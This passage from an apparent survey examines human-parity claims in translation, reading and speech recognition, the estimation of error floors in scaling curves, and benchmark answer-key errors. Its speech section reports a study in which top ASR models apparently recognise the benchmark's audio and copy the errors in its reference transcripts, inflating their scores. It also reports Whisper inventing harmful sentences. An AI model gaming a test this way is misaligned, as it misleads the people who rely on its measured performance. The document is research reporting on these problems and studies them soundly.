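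Antonio Toral and colleagues noted in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that half of the Chinese test articles had been written in English and translated into Chinese for the competition. Translated text tends to be simpler and to keep traces of the original language, so it is easier to translate back into English than text first written in Chinese. The human translations were significantly better than Microsoft's on the articles first written in Chinese, but there was no clear difference on those first written in English. They also found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and were better at distinguishing human from machine work.

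Members of both groups then worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). They found significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in Microsoft's and attributed the finding of parity to weaknesses in the evaluation. These weaknesses were a serious problem for the whole field, because Microsoft had followed what was then considered good practice and in some respects improved on it.

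At least one later claim withstood these objections. The 2019 WMT competition produced claims of parity or better for English to German, English to Russian and German to English. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) describes a new evaluation with more context and more proficient raters, whose results refuted all the claims except parity for English to German.

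By 2025 WMT's organisers had acted on much of the criticism by giving systems whole documents, relying on professional annotators, and choosing passages for their difficulty. In their report on that year's results, subtitled *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*, they complained that ordinary news text had become too easy to separate the best systems. That is a big change from 2018, but it doesn't amount to parity everywhere. A result for news between two widely used languages is weak evidence of parity for a novel, a contract, or a language with few translated texts to learn from.

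### Reading comprehension and the crowd

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (2016), tests reading with questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where the right answer is always a phrase copied from the paragraph. The human score came from grading one online worker's answer to each question against other workers' answers. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human score for exact matches, and news reports announced that machines could read better than people.

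An exact match requires the same words, so a person who answers "in 1912" when the key has only "1912" gets no credit. "SQuAD: 100,000+ Questions for Machine Comprehension of Text" reports that most of the human mismatches were of this kind, rather than real disagreements about the answer. A system trained on tens of thousands of these answers learns how long a typical one is, but the workers had no such training. On a looser score that gives partial credit for shared words, people were still ahead when the first announcements appeared, though systems later passed them on that score too.

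SuperGLUE (2019) combines eight language tasks, including drawing inferences and working out what a pronoun refers to. It took some of its human scores from earlier papers. For the other tasks, online workers completed a short training exercise and answered a sample of the questions, and their answers were combined by majority vote. Systems passed the average human score in early 2021.

Simone Tedeschi and colleagues examined both benchmarks in a 2023 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* They pointed out that people had often answered only a small sample of the questions, while systems answered the whole test. The answer keys contained errors, and some questions had accidental clues that a system could learn from the training data without understanding the text. Human scores were hard to compare across tasks because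 some were averages over individuals and others were majority votes. Published descriptions said little about who the workers were, what they were paid or how well they were prepared.

Of these faults, majority voting raises the measured human score, as it did in Lippmann's business-news figures, while low pay and brief training lower it. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so a system's lead of a point or less over the human score is not evidence that it reads better than people.

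Answer keys cause even more trouble when the questions are matters of judgement. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations, and put them to 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A system that reproduced that key perfectly would look superhuman while disagreeing with most people. Participants answered on sliding scales, which is slightly different from how the benchmarks pose the questions. Ying and colleagues also deliberately chose subjective tasks, so the result doesn't transfer to SQuAD, where the answer is in the paragraph.

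### Which flaws helped whom

| Claim | Flaws that favoured the machine | Flaws that favoured people |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 2015 | Many dog breeds; a key that rewards the labellers' habits; an annotator with limited practice | Use of the better of two annotators |
| Translation, 2018 | Single sentences; non-professional raters; source text translated from English | None of comparable size |
| Reading, 2018 to 2021 | Exact wording; accidental clues; workers with little training | Majority votes on some tasks |

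Some faults in the tests, such as plain labelling errors, counted against both humans and machines. The rest mostly favoured the machine, because a system trains on thousands or millions of examples from the same source as the test and can adapt to the peculiarities of the questions and the answer key. The people in these studies usually had a few hours at most to learn them.

Later progress bore out the claim about images, at least for average error on ImageNet, though in the last direct comparison the best human labeller still matched the machines on everyday objects. The 2018 translation claim failed on its own test material, but the 2019 result for English to German held up under a stricter evaluation, so systems did reach parity soon afterwards for at least one language pair and one kind of text. The reading claims are harder to settle. Language models have improved enormously since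 2021, but that doesn't correct the flaws in the old human scores, and a fair verdict would require well-prepared people to answer the same questions as the systems, graded against a corrected answer key.

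## Fitting error curves: what scaling studies since 2017 say about a floor

The error records for digits, speech and photographs mix many methods, because each new best result usually came from a new kind of system. Scaling studies are more systematic because researchers train one kind of model many times, with increasing amounts of data or computation, and fit a curve to the results. Many of these curves contain a constant that looks like an error floor. However, estimates of that constant depend heavily on the range of data or computation tested, and for language models it doesn't measure the rate of wrong answers.

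### The curve and the halving rule

The usual form is

E(n) = c + a·n^(−b).

Here n is the amount of training data or computation, and E(n) is the error rate of a system trained with that amount. The term a·n^(−b) is the reducible error, which shrinks as n grows. The exponent b sets how fast it shrinks: multiplying n by ten multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−b), from any starting point. The coefficient a scales the reducible error, so a method with half the a has half the reducible error at every n. The constant c is the supposed floor, the error rate that would remain with unlimited n.

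If c is zero, E plotted against n on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −b. A positive c makes the curve level off as n grows.

Keysers cites a rule of thumb for character recognition that ten times the training data roughly halves the error rate. This corresponds to a curve with no floor and b = log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 halvings, so it needs 10^6.64, or about 4.4 million, times the data. A recogniser that reached 1% with the 60,000 training digits in MNIST would need about 264 billion digits to reach 0.01%. An error rate can therefore get stuck well above zero even without a floor, because nobody can collect enough data.

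### Learning curves for speech, photographs and text

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu looked for such curves in four areas in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models on subsets of each training set, roughly doubling the subset's size at each step and searching for the best model each time. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors. Over most of the range, the results lay close to straight lines on logarithmic axes. The last two columns of this table follow from the exponents.

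| Task | What the researchers measured | b | Left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Character error rate | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| ImageNet photographs, one guess | Error rate | 0.309 | 49% | 9 times |
| ImageNet photographs, five guesses | Error rate | 0.488 | 33% | 4 times |
| German to English translation | Share of wrong words or word pieces | 0.128 | 74% | about 225 times |
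| Predicting the next word | Loss (a measure of surprise) | 0.066 | 86% | about 39,000 times |

The exponents for speech and for single guesses at photographs almost exactly match the old halving rule. The two ImageNet rows come from the same models and photographs, so b depends on both the task and the scoring.

Better designs moved the curves down without making them steeper, which means they changed a in the formula but not the exponent b. Two speech recognisers with very different internal structures had the same exponent as each other, and so did two kinds of network that predicted words. Earlier theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.5, cutting the error rate a hundredfold would take 10,000 times the data instead of 4.4 million times. Hestness and colleagues found no way to raise b, though they suggested trying filtered or artificially varied training data.

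Their speech experiments also show how easily a plateau can be mistaken for a floor. A recogniser with 1.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) stopped improving after about 170 hours of training speech, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours. One with 87 million stayed close to the trend for much longer. Someone who trained only the smallest model could have fitted a curve with a convincing constant, but that constant would have reflected the model's limited capacity, not a limit in the recordings. The decade-long plateau in conversational speech recognition was likewise caused by a limit of the method.

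Poor tuning had a similar effect. On the largest training sets, the language models' error began to drift above the straight line. Increasing the batch size (how many examples a model processes before each adjustment) and the learning rate (how large each adjustment is) usually closed much of the gap.

Hestness and colleagues expected real tasks to have a floor, because of ambiguous inputs and mislabelled examples, but they reached one only on toy problems. Their straight lines therefore show only that c was too small to notice at the error rates they reached. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that later theoretical work had explained why error follows a power law but not why it levels off.

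### What a test set can tell apart

Suppose a system starts with a 1% error rate and follows the halving rule. If there is no floor, its error rate falls to 0.50%, 0.25% and 0.125% after successive tenfold increases in training data. If there is a floor of 0.2%, only the other 0.8 percentage points halve, and the error rate falls to 0.60%, 0.40% and 0.30%. The last column shows a third possibility, a curve with no floor but a smaller exponent.

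| Training data | No floor, b = 0.30 | Floor of 0.2%, b = 0.30 | No floor, b = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 times | 0.50% | 0.60% | 0.63% |
| 100 times | 0.25% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| 1,000 times | 0.125% | 0.30% | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.016% | 0.21% | 0.063% |

On a test of 10,000 items, the first two curves predict 50 and 60 errors after the first tenfold increase in training data. Chance alone typically moves such counts by seven or eight. Researchers who treated anything above 55 errors as a sign of the floor would choose the wrong curve about one time in four. To be right 19 times out of 20, they would need about 60,000 test items. The curves separate further with more training data. At 100 times the starting amount, they predict 25 and 40 errors, and a similar cutoff fails about one time in ten. At 1,000 times, it fails about one time in 40.

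Keysers cites a rule of thumb that differences of more than 0.1 percentage points on MNIST's 10,000 test digits may be significant, which puts the difference between 0.50% and 0.60% at the threshold. When he compared actual systems by repeatedly resampling the test digits, a difference of 0.12 points had a 92% probability of being a real improvement, and a difference of 0.14 points had a 96% probability. Those comparisons benefited from testing both systems on the same digits, an advantage that is missing when one system's score is compared with a predicted curve.

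The example also makes the researchers' task easier than it is by assuming that they know b. In practice they estimate b, c and a together, and a smaller exponent can produce nearly the same curve as a floor. The second and third curves in the table are never more than 0.03 points apart up to 100 times the data. They predict 60 and 63 errors on 10,000 items after the first step, and the same number after the second. Yet at a million times the data, the curve with the floor predicts more than three times as many errors as the other. Researchers fitting only the first three rows could choose either curve, and their choice would determine whether the forecast levels off.

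### Irreducible loss and wrong answers

Most recent scaling studies of AI models look at models that predict text, and they measure loss instead of an error rate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. For a series of fair coin tosses, the lowest possible loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

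In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted a power law plus a constant to the loss of models trained on images, videos and mathematics problems. They read the constant as the entropy of the data, which is the average surprise left for a perfect predictor. The rest of the loss comes from errors in the model's probabilities. In some cases, different curves gave nearly the same constant. For photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, extending the curve for computation gave 602 nats per image, and extending the curve for data gave 599. For text, they could not yet get a meaningful estimate, even from the largest language models of the time.

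Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published an estimate for text based on more than 400 models. With N as the number of parameters and D as the number of training tokens, their fitted loss was

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) fits a language model's loss as the sum of three terms. It interprets the first, a constant 1.69, as the entropy of natural text. A loss of 1.69 nats is equivalent to guessing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens each time. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data.

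This constant measures how unpredictable the next token is, not how often a model answers wrongly. Suppose a shop closes at noon, and people asked when it closes reply "noon", "midday" or "twelve" equally often. If each reply counts as one token, even a perfect model has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, because no model can predict which of the three comes next. But all three replies are correct, so its error rate can be zero. Theoretical bounds on how often a language model must make false statements therefore need separate arguments.

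The two floors are related when the task is to choose a class for an ambiguous input. For the identical scans, 80% of which come from healthy patients, the lowest possible error rate is 20% and the lowest possible loss is 0.50 nats. These are still different quantities in different units. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) treats them as one in the phrase "irreducible entropy (Bayes error)", which encourages readers to interpret a fitted constant for text as a limit on accuracy.

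Henighan and colleagues took models trained to predict the pixels of small images and trained them further to classify ImageNet photographs. For models with more than about 10 million parameters, the loss on pixels was already flattening out near the constant term in its fitted curve. But classification error kept falling along a straight line on logarithmic axes as the models grew, with no clear floor in the range tested. The last small improvements in predicting pixels apparently carried a lot of information about what the pictures showed.

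Their results on mathematics go further because the true entropy is known. Each problem has a single answer that follows from the question, so a perfect solver would have no loss. The fitted "irreducible" loss was still 0.28 when the curve was fitted against model size and 0.14 when it was fitted against computation. The test problems were harder than those in training, so part of the constant probably reflects a distribution shift. Training settings may also have affected the second figure.

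### How stable the constant is

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) revised the constant from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, and the exponent for data from 0.285 to 0.366. They recovered 240 of the original training results from the colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the same formula again. The original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it found the best curve.

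This small change considerably affects estimates of how close models are to the floor. The 2022 study also produced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With unrounded values, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.92 for Chinchilla, of which 0.23 is reducible, meaning that larger models and more data could remove it. The corrected formula predicts 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible. The corrected total is less than 3% higher, but the reducible part is almost a third smaller.

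Even with correct fitting, very different curves can match the same results. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training results and searched for curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest training run. Depending on the data set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach the same loss. Some of this spread arose because the standard procedure had again missed the best fit. But on artificial data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. As in the table of error rates above, a higher floor with a steeper decline can look almost the same as a lower floor with a gentler one.

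Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found the same weakness when they fitted separate curves to independent samples of 128 training runs on small models. The curves agreed near the data, but their constants varied enormously, and the researchers concluded that estimates of the constant are unreliable until the curve begins to flatten. The constant can also affect which of two designs appears better. They compared two places to put normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a stable range. The design that did worse in the experiments would overtake the other at larger sizes if each had its own constant, but not if they shared one.

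Researchers still have good reason to include a constant. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits curves to six language models in the Pythia family, and leaving out the constant changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and makes the fit much worse. But a constant that helps describe existing results is much weaker evidence about results researchers don't yet have. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the standard formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the fitted and predicted models widens.

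A loss that some model has already achieved gives a firmer limit, since the floor cannot be higher. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for its test text, while the best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. That result shows only that the floor is at or below 0.638, so the 0.593 figure depends on the extrapolation. The study repeats its analysis with 0.638 as the floor to see how much its results change.

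### Estimating the floor from human votes

The other way to estimate a floor is from human labels, without fitting a curve. Ishida and colleagues have many people assign each input to one of two classes, and use the share who choose the less popular class as an estimate of the less likely class's probability. The average of these shares over all the inputs is the estimated Bayes error. Three images with votes of 50–0, 45–5 and 30–20 contribute 0%, 10% and 40%, for an average of 16.7%. The calculation needs neither a trained model nor the images themselves.

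The method needs the votes to reflect, on average, the real probability of each class given the input. The test on tiny pictures did not meet this condition, because the answer key was based on more information than the labellers saw. Careless votes are also a problem, because with 50 labellers per image, one stray vote on every twentieth image produces an estimated floor of 0.1%. The method is therefore better suited to tasks with floors of several percent than to clean digits, where the best systems already have error rates of about 0.1%.

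Too few labellers cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. An image that is truly a toss-up should contribute 0.5. With two labellers, it contributes nothing when they agree and 0.5 when they disagree. Each happens half the time, so the average is 0.25. With 50 labellers, the average rises to about 0.44. Ishida and colleagues prove an upper limit on this bias, but for 50 labellers and 10,000 images the limit is about 41 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful when the estimate itself is a few percent. They also give an unbiased version, but it requires knowing which class is really more likely for each image, and people can't agree on that for the most ambiguous images.

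They collected several labels for each test picture in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, and applied the basic method. The task was to separate five kinds of garment, including shirts, dresses and coats, from the other five categories. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48%, and a standard image-recognition network had an error rate of 3.85% against labels drawn from the same votes. The network was evidently close to the limit for this version of the task, and the researchers thought a better network might close the gap.

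### What can move the exponent and the floor

The 3.48% limit applies to images of 28 by 28 pixels. The original photographs were in colour, 51 by 73 pixels, and much clearer. Classifying the same clothes from those photographs would be a different task with a lower Bayes error.

Text behaves in the same way. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) bases its theory on the fact that the next token becomes more predictable as a model sees more of the preceding text. Extra context can leave the next token's entropy unchanged but can never raise it. A constant fitted to models that read 500 tokens at a time is therefore not a floor for models that can read a whole book or look things up.

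If a better method lowers a fitted c, that c was not the true Bayes error, which no method can lower. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives a hint that this can happen. It fits curves to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing one token after another, and finds a higher irreducible loss than for ordinary language models. It defines irreducible loss as the entropy of the process that produced the data, which should be the same for both. Part of the difference may come from how the two kinds of model calculate their loss, but the fitted values can't both be purely properties of the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) offers a reason to expect such differences. In its theoretical model, a given network design can't express some of the skills needed to predict text, and a more expressive design lowers the loss that remains however large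 the network becomes.

The exponent, b, seems harder to change. Hestness and colleagues altered it by allowing five guesses instead of one in the scoring, but not by changing the network. A hundredfold improvement can take 10,000 times the data or millions of times, depending on b, so a method that raised b could matter more in practice than the exact value of c.

Sometimes the remaining loss is a matter of taste or judgement, and neither more data nor more context will remove it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) considers a company whose quality standard requires a loss below that level, and advises redefining the task so that the subjective part is no longer automated.

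## Speech and handwriting transcription after the parity claims, 2020 to 2026

IBM set the record error rate on the Switchboard calls, 4.3%, in 2021. In March 2026 the lowest average error rate on the main public comparison of speech recognisers was 5.42%. The newer figure is higher because the recordings are different, and a good part of the 5.42% comes from mistakes in the reference transcripts.

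### Public tests, private tests and corrected keys

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has run the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard since 2023. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and an updated version gives results for 86 systems as of 27 March 2026. The main ranking averages a system's word error rate over eight collections of short English clips, including audiobooks, TED talks, meetings, company earnings calls and speeches in the European Parliament. The top five systems are within 0.4 percentage points of one another. Whisper large v3, a widely used open model from OpenAI, averages 7.44%.

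With gaps this small, errors in the keys can easily change the order. The testing company Artificial Analysis corrected the keys by hand for six earnings calls and part of VoxPopuli, the Parliament collection. In one speech the original key had "third counties" for "third countries", and in another it left out the speaker's opening "Thank you". *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) reports that with the corrected keys, the average system's error rate fell by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on the earnings calls. Only Google's Chirp 2 scored worse on the corrected VoxPopuli key, by 1.4 points, possibly because its output had matched some of the original key's mistakes. The company dropped a collection of meetings from its test because correcting the transcripts would have required too many judgement calls.

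Artificial Analysis also made a private test from 469 recordings of people reading out the kind of request they might give a voice assistant.

| Recordings | Answer key | Lowest error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short English clips, average of eight public collections | Original | 5.42% | Srivastav and colleagues |
| Long English recordings, average of four public collections | Original | 7.32% | Srivastav and colleagues |
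| Read speech in five other European languages | Original | 2.67% | Srivastav and colleagues |
| European Parliament speeches | Corrected | 1.7% | Artificial Analysis |
| Earnings calls | Corrected | 4.1% | Artificial Analysis |
| Requests to voice assistants (private) | Checked by hand | 1.6% | Artificial Analysis |

The lowest figures come from fairly easy speech. The people in the private test read from a script, and about 70% of the recordings come from quiet rooms. Still, these error rates were falling quickly in 2026. The lowest combined error rate on the three Artificial Analysis tests was 2.3% in February. By September, a system from the Chinese company StepFun had reached 1.7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). If the tests stayed the same, the error rate fell by about a quarter in seven months.

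In May 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard added 11 private test sets, with about 30 hours of scripted and conversational English in five national accents. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) explains that if the recordings were public, developers could train on them or look for closely similar training data. The leaderboard publishes averages by accent and type of speech but no scores for individual sets, since developers could use them to tune their systems. The default ranking still excludes the private sets. They come from two companies that also sell speech data to developers, so a system trained on one company's data could have an advantage on that company's test.

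### Ordinary radio

The Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, recorded 785 web streams of religious radio stations in July 2025 and transcribed more than 700,000 recordings with a faster version of Whisper large v3. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues, 2026) compares machine and human transcripts of 599 clips, about nine hours of audio. The machine's error rate was 5.14%. A second person transcribed 100 of the clips, and the two human versions differed by 2.57%.

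The gap, which Bestvater and colleagues call modest, is probably larger than it looks. The 2.57% includes both people's mistakes, so if they erred equally often and independently, each got about 1.3% of the words wrong. The machine's 5.14% also includes about 1.3 points of mistakes in the human reference, which leaves roughly 3.9% for the machine. On those assumptions, it made three times as many errors as a person, not twice as many. The estimate is rough because the human comparison misses words that both people misheard in the same way and covers only a sixth of the clips.

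Better systems existed than the version of Whisper that Pew used, which has an average error rate of 7.83% on the leaderboard, against 5.42% for the best system. Its error rate on radio ranged from 3.9% on sermons and services to 7.6% on programmes with callers. It was 7.3% on the one-fifth of clips that an automatic check marked as poor audio, and 4.7% on the rest.

### Models that reproduce the key's mistakes

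In August 2026, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI, a company that sells voice models, published evidence that some high scores on VoxPopuli come partly from reproducing errors in the reference transcripts. Their paper, *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, tested 11 open models, none of them Hume's.

To find errors in the key, the researchers first had four of the models transcribe every clip, then flagged the places where all four contradicted the key in the same way. They flagged 1,113 places, affecting 40% of the clips and roughly 3% of the words. As a check, they compared these with human corrections from Artificial Analysis, which included 93% of them. None of the four models could have reproduced an error it had helped to flag, so the researchers scored each one against errors flagged by the other three.

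| | Six best-scoring models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on VoxPopuli | 5.4–5.8% | 6.5% or more |
| Flagged errors reproduced | 18–30% | 2–9% |
| Errors reproduced, using the human corrections | 38–52% | 7–19% |
| Flagged errors reproduced on new Parliament recordings | 12–19% | 7–14% |

The six best-scoring models reproduce 18–30% of the errors in the reference transcripts, which affect 3% of the words. This lowers their measured error rates by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. Copying these errors lowers the other five models' rates by at most 0.3 points. The top six lead the other five by 0.7 points or more, so copying could account for a substantial part of the lead.

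Lebryk and colleagues infer that any model with an error rate below 3% on VoxPopuli must be reproducing errors in the reference transcripts, because label noise would give even a flawless transcriber an error rate of about 3%. The exact threshold is uncertain, since the panel will have flagged some correct words and missed some wrong ones, but the 3.5-point improvement that Artificial Analysis measured suggests a similar amount of noise. None of the 11 models is close to 3% yet, but the six best-scoring ones already copy some of the errors.

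Several of the controls test whether a model matches a wrong key simply because it misrecognized the speech. Many speeches open with "Thank you, Mr President", which the key usually omits. Given the whole clip, the six models almost never transcribed the thanks. When the researchers cut the clip to its opening words, the models transcribed them between 67% and 100% of the time. The models could evidently recognize the words, but something in the rest of the clip made them leave them out.

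To find out what led the models to reproduce errors in the test's answer key, Lebryk and colleagues had synthetic voices read out what the speakers had actually said. When the voices imitated speakers from the test, the models reproduced the key's errors about as often as they did on the real recordings. With a generic voice, many of the models did so much less often. The researchers also added eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of real test clips. For five of the six models, the share of errors reproduced fell from 18–30% to 3–6%. The sixth, IBM's Granite, hardly changed. Adding a different clip from VoxPopuli instead had no such effect. Most of these models apparently detect the sound of the benchmark and adjust their transcripts to suit it.

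The researchers then collected new Parliament recordings from June 2026, after all the models had finished training, and followed the original procedure closely enough that the key contained the same kinds of error. On average, the six models reproduced 22% of the key's errors in the old test and about 14% in the new one, while the other five rose from 5% to 11%. The gap between the groups shrank from about 17 percentage points to 4, which is good evidence that much of the difference is specific to the old recordings.

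The new recordings also show that the 18–30% figure overstates the problem. Models still reproduced 7–19% of the supposed errors in speeches they had never encountered. Some of these matches may reflect a general tendency to tidy up speech, as official transcripts do, and in some places the key may have been right and the panel wrong. One of the six models, Microsoft's Phi-4, reproduced errors just as often on the new recordings as on the old.

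Another test replaced a spoken number with silence. The best-scoring models still wrote the exact number up to about 40% of the time on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and somewhat less often on new recordings. A number is sometimes easy to guess from the sentence, so the researchers also compared identical sentences in different voices. Several models assigned the missing number a higher probability when given the real test recordings or imitations of the test speakers than when given a generic voice.

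It isn't clear how the models acquired this behaviour. Speaker overlap alone cannot explain it. About 40% of the VoxPopuli test speakers also appear in the training portion, an overlap like the one that concerned IBM on Switchboard, but the six models reproduced 22% of errors for those speakers and 26% for the others. Test data may have leaked into training, or developers may have repeatedly kept whichever version scored best. Few developers publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell.

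Hume has a commercial interest in showing that other companies' scores are inflated. But its main result does not depend on Hume alone, since another company supplied the human corrections, which produced nearly the same ranking. Eric Bezzam, who works on the leaderboard, also co-wrote the accompanying post, *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, 2026). The models mostly transcribed other recordings faithfully, so the copying inflates their scores but does not necessarily make them worse to use.

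### Speakers whom the average leaves out

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when people from both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary and grammar could not explain it. The systems were worse at recognising Black speakers' pronunciation.

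The interviews with Black speakers came from a collection called CORAAL, which is now one of the four in the leaderboard's ranking for long recordings. Its effect on the scores is large. The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models* gives an average of 5.04% for RevAI Fusion, a commercial system, in an earlier edition of that ranking. In March 2026 the same system had 9.54%. If the earlier average covered the other three collections and nothing else changed, its error rate on CORAAL would be

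4 × 9.54 − 3 × 5.04 ≈ 23%.

This suggests that a system with an error rate near 5% on three collections can have a rate several times higher on a fourth. The difference does not measure a racial gap, because informal interviews are harder to transcribe than TED talks regardless of who is speaking.

Results for non-native speakers are more encouraging. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic speech recognition for non-native English*, tested five systems, and the lowest match error rates were 5.4% on read speech and 6.3% on spontaneous speech. Match error rate is similar to WER but cannot exceed 100%, because its denominator includes inserted words.

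Speech recognition systems still have much more difficulty with young children. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* describes a model trained specifically on children's speech, with a word error rate of 5% for speakers aged 12 and over, about 10% for ages 5 to 11, and 31% for ages 3 and 4. Its overall average would therefore depend mostly on how many 3- and 4-year-olds were in the test. The model did better in every age group than two versions of Whisper, including one adapted to children.

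The main tests left out some groups until recently. The leaderboard added Egyptian and Nigerian English only in November 2026, as Bezzam (2026) announced in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*.

### Invented passages and wrong numbers

Speech recognisers sometimes transcribe words that nobody said. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, found whole invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of the Whisper transcripts they examined. About 38% of the inventions were explicitly harmful, for example describing violence or making false claims about a person. Inventions were more common when speakers left long pauses, as people with aphasia, a language disorder, often do.

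This problem barely changes the word error rate. If a system adds ten invented words to one clip in 100, and the average clip has 25 words, the rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points, about the difference between first and fifth place on the leaderboard.

The test with silenced numbers gives some newer evidence. Whisper large v3 reproduced very few of the key's errors, but it still wrote the exact missing number in 8% of the VoxPopuli cases and 6% of those from new recordings. The test counts only correct guesses, so it would miss a wrong number written in the silence. In the radio study, software separated music from speech and detected where people were talking before Whisper transcribed anything, which should prevent some inventions. Inserted words still amounted to 1.5% of the reference words on AM stations and 1.7% on FM. The count doesn't distinguish a stray word from part of an invented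 sentence, so most of these insertions may have been ordinary slips.

WER weights all words equally, which also matters when software acts on the transcript. Voice Code Bench, a test that joined the leaderboard in December 2026, has 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 exact values such as phone numbers, file paths and dollar amounts. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, report that Whisper large v3 and a model from NVIDIA both had a WER of about 10%. Whisper preserved 87.3% of the values and the NVIDIA model 78.8%, so the NVIDIA model lost about two-thirds more values than Whisper (about 314 versus 188). A language model judged the transcripts, accepting a value if it was spelled out unambiguously.

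### Reading whole numbers

Handwritten numbers present the same difficulty, since one misread digit makes the whole postal code wrong. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) used recovered information about who wrote each NIST digit to assemble 10,000 five-digit US ZIP codes, each from one person's handwriting. The best classifier tested, an ordinary convolutional network, misread 0.83% of the standard MNIST test digits and 2.99% of the ZIP codes.

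If a system misreads each digit with probability e, and the mistakes are independent, it gets a number of k digits wrong with probability

1 − (1 − e)^k.

If digit errors are independent, a digit error rate of 0.83% means that 4.1% of five-digit ZIP codes and 12.5% of 16-digit card numbers would contain at least one error. Getting 99% of ZIP codes right would require a digit error rate of about 0.2%.

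The actual error rate of 2.99% is lower than the predicted 4.1%. Wagstaff attributes this to ZIP codes having a different mix of digits, with fewer 8s and 9s. The choice of writers probably also lowered the rate, because students, whose digits are harder to read, wrote half of the MNIST test but were only about one in seven of the writers available for the ZIP codes. Mistakes may also cluster, because a person whose 4s look like 9s can cause two misread digits in the same code, which still counts as one wrong code.

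About half of the wrong answers were not valid ZIP codes, so a sorting office could detect them automatically and pass them to a person. The other half, 1.51% of all the codes, were real ZIP codes for somewhere else. The best network's error rate also varied by region, from 0% in one part of Vermont to 8% around Los Angeles. With only about 100 codes per region, some of this variation is chance. But some digits are harder to read than others, so people whose ZIP codes contain them face a higher risk of errors through no choice of their own.

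*Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model* (Pedersen, Holsbø and colleagues, 2021) describes the use of such a system to transcribe 2.3 million handwritten three-digit occupation codes from the Norwegian census of 1950. The team set 97% accuracy as human level because they expected a person to misread no more than 3% of the codes. This was a planning assumption, not based on measured human accuracy. The final system met the target through selective prediction, with people transcribing the 3% of codes for which its confidence was lowest. At 97% accuracy, about 68,000 of the codes it transcribed automatically would still be wrong.

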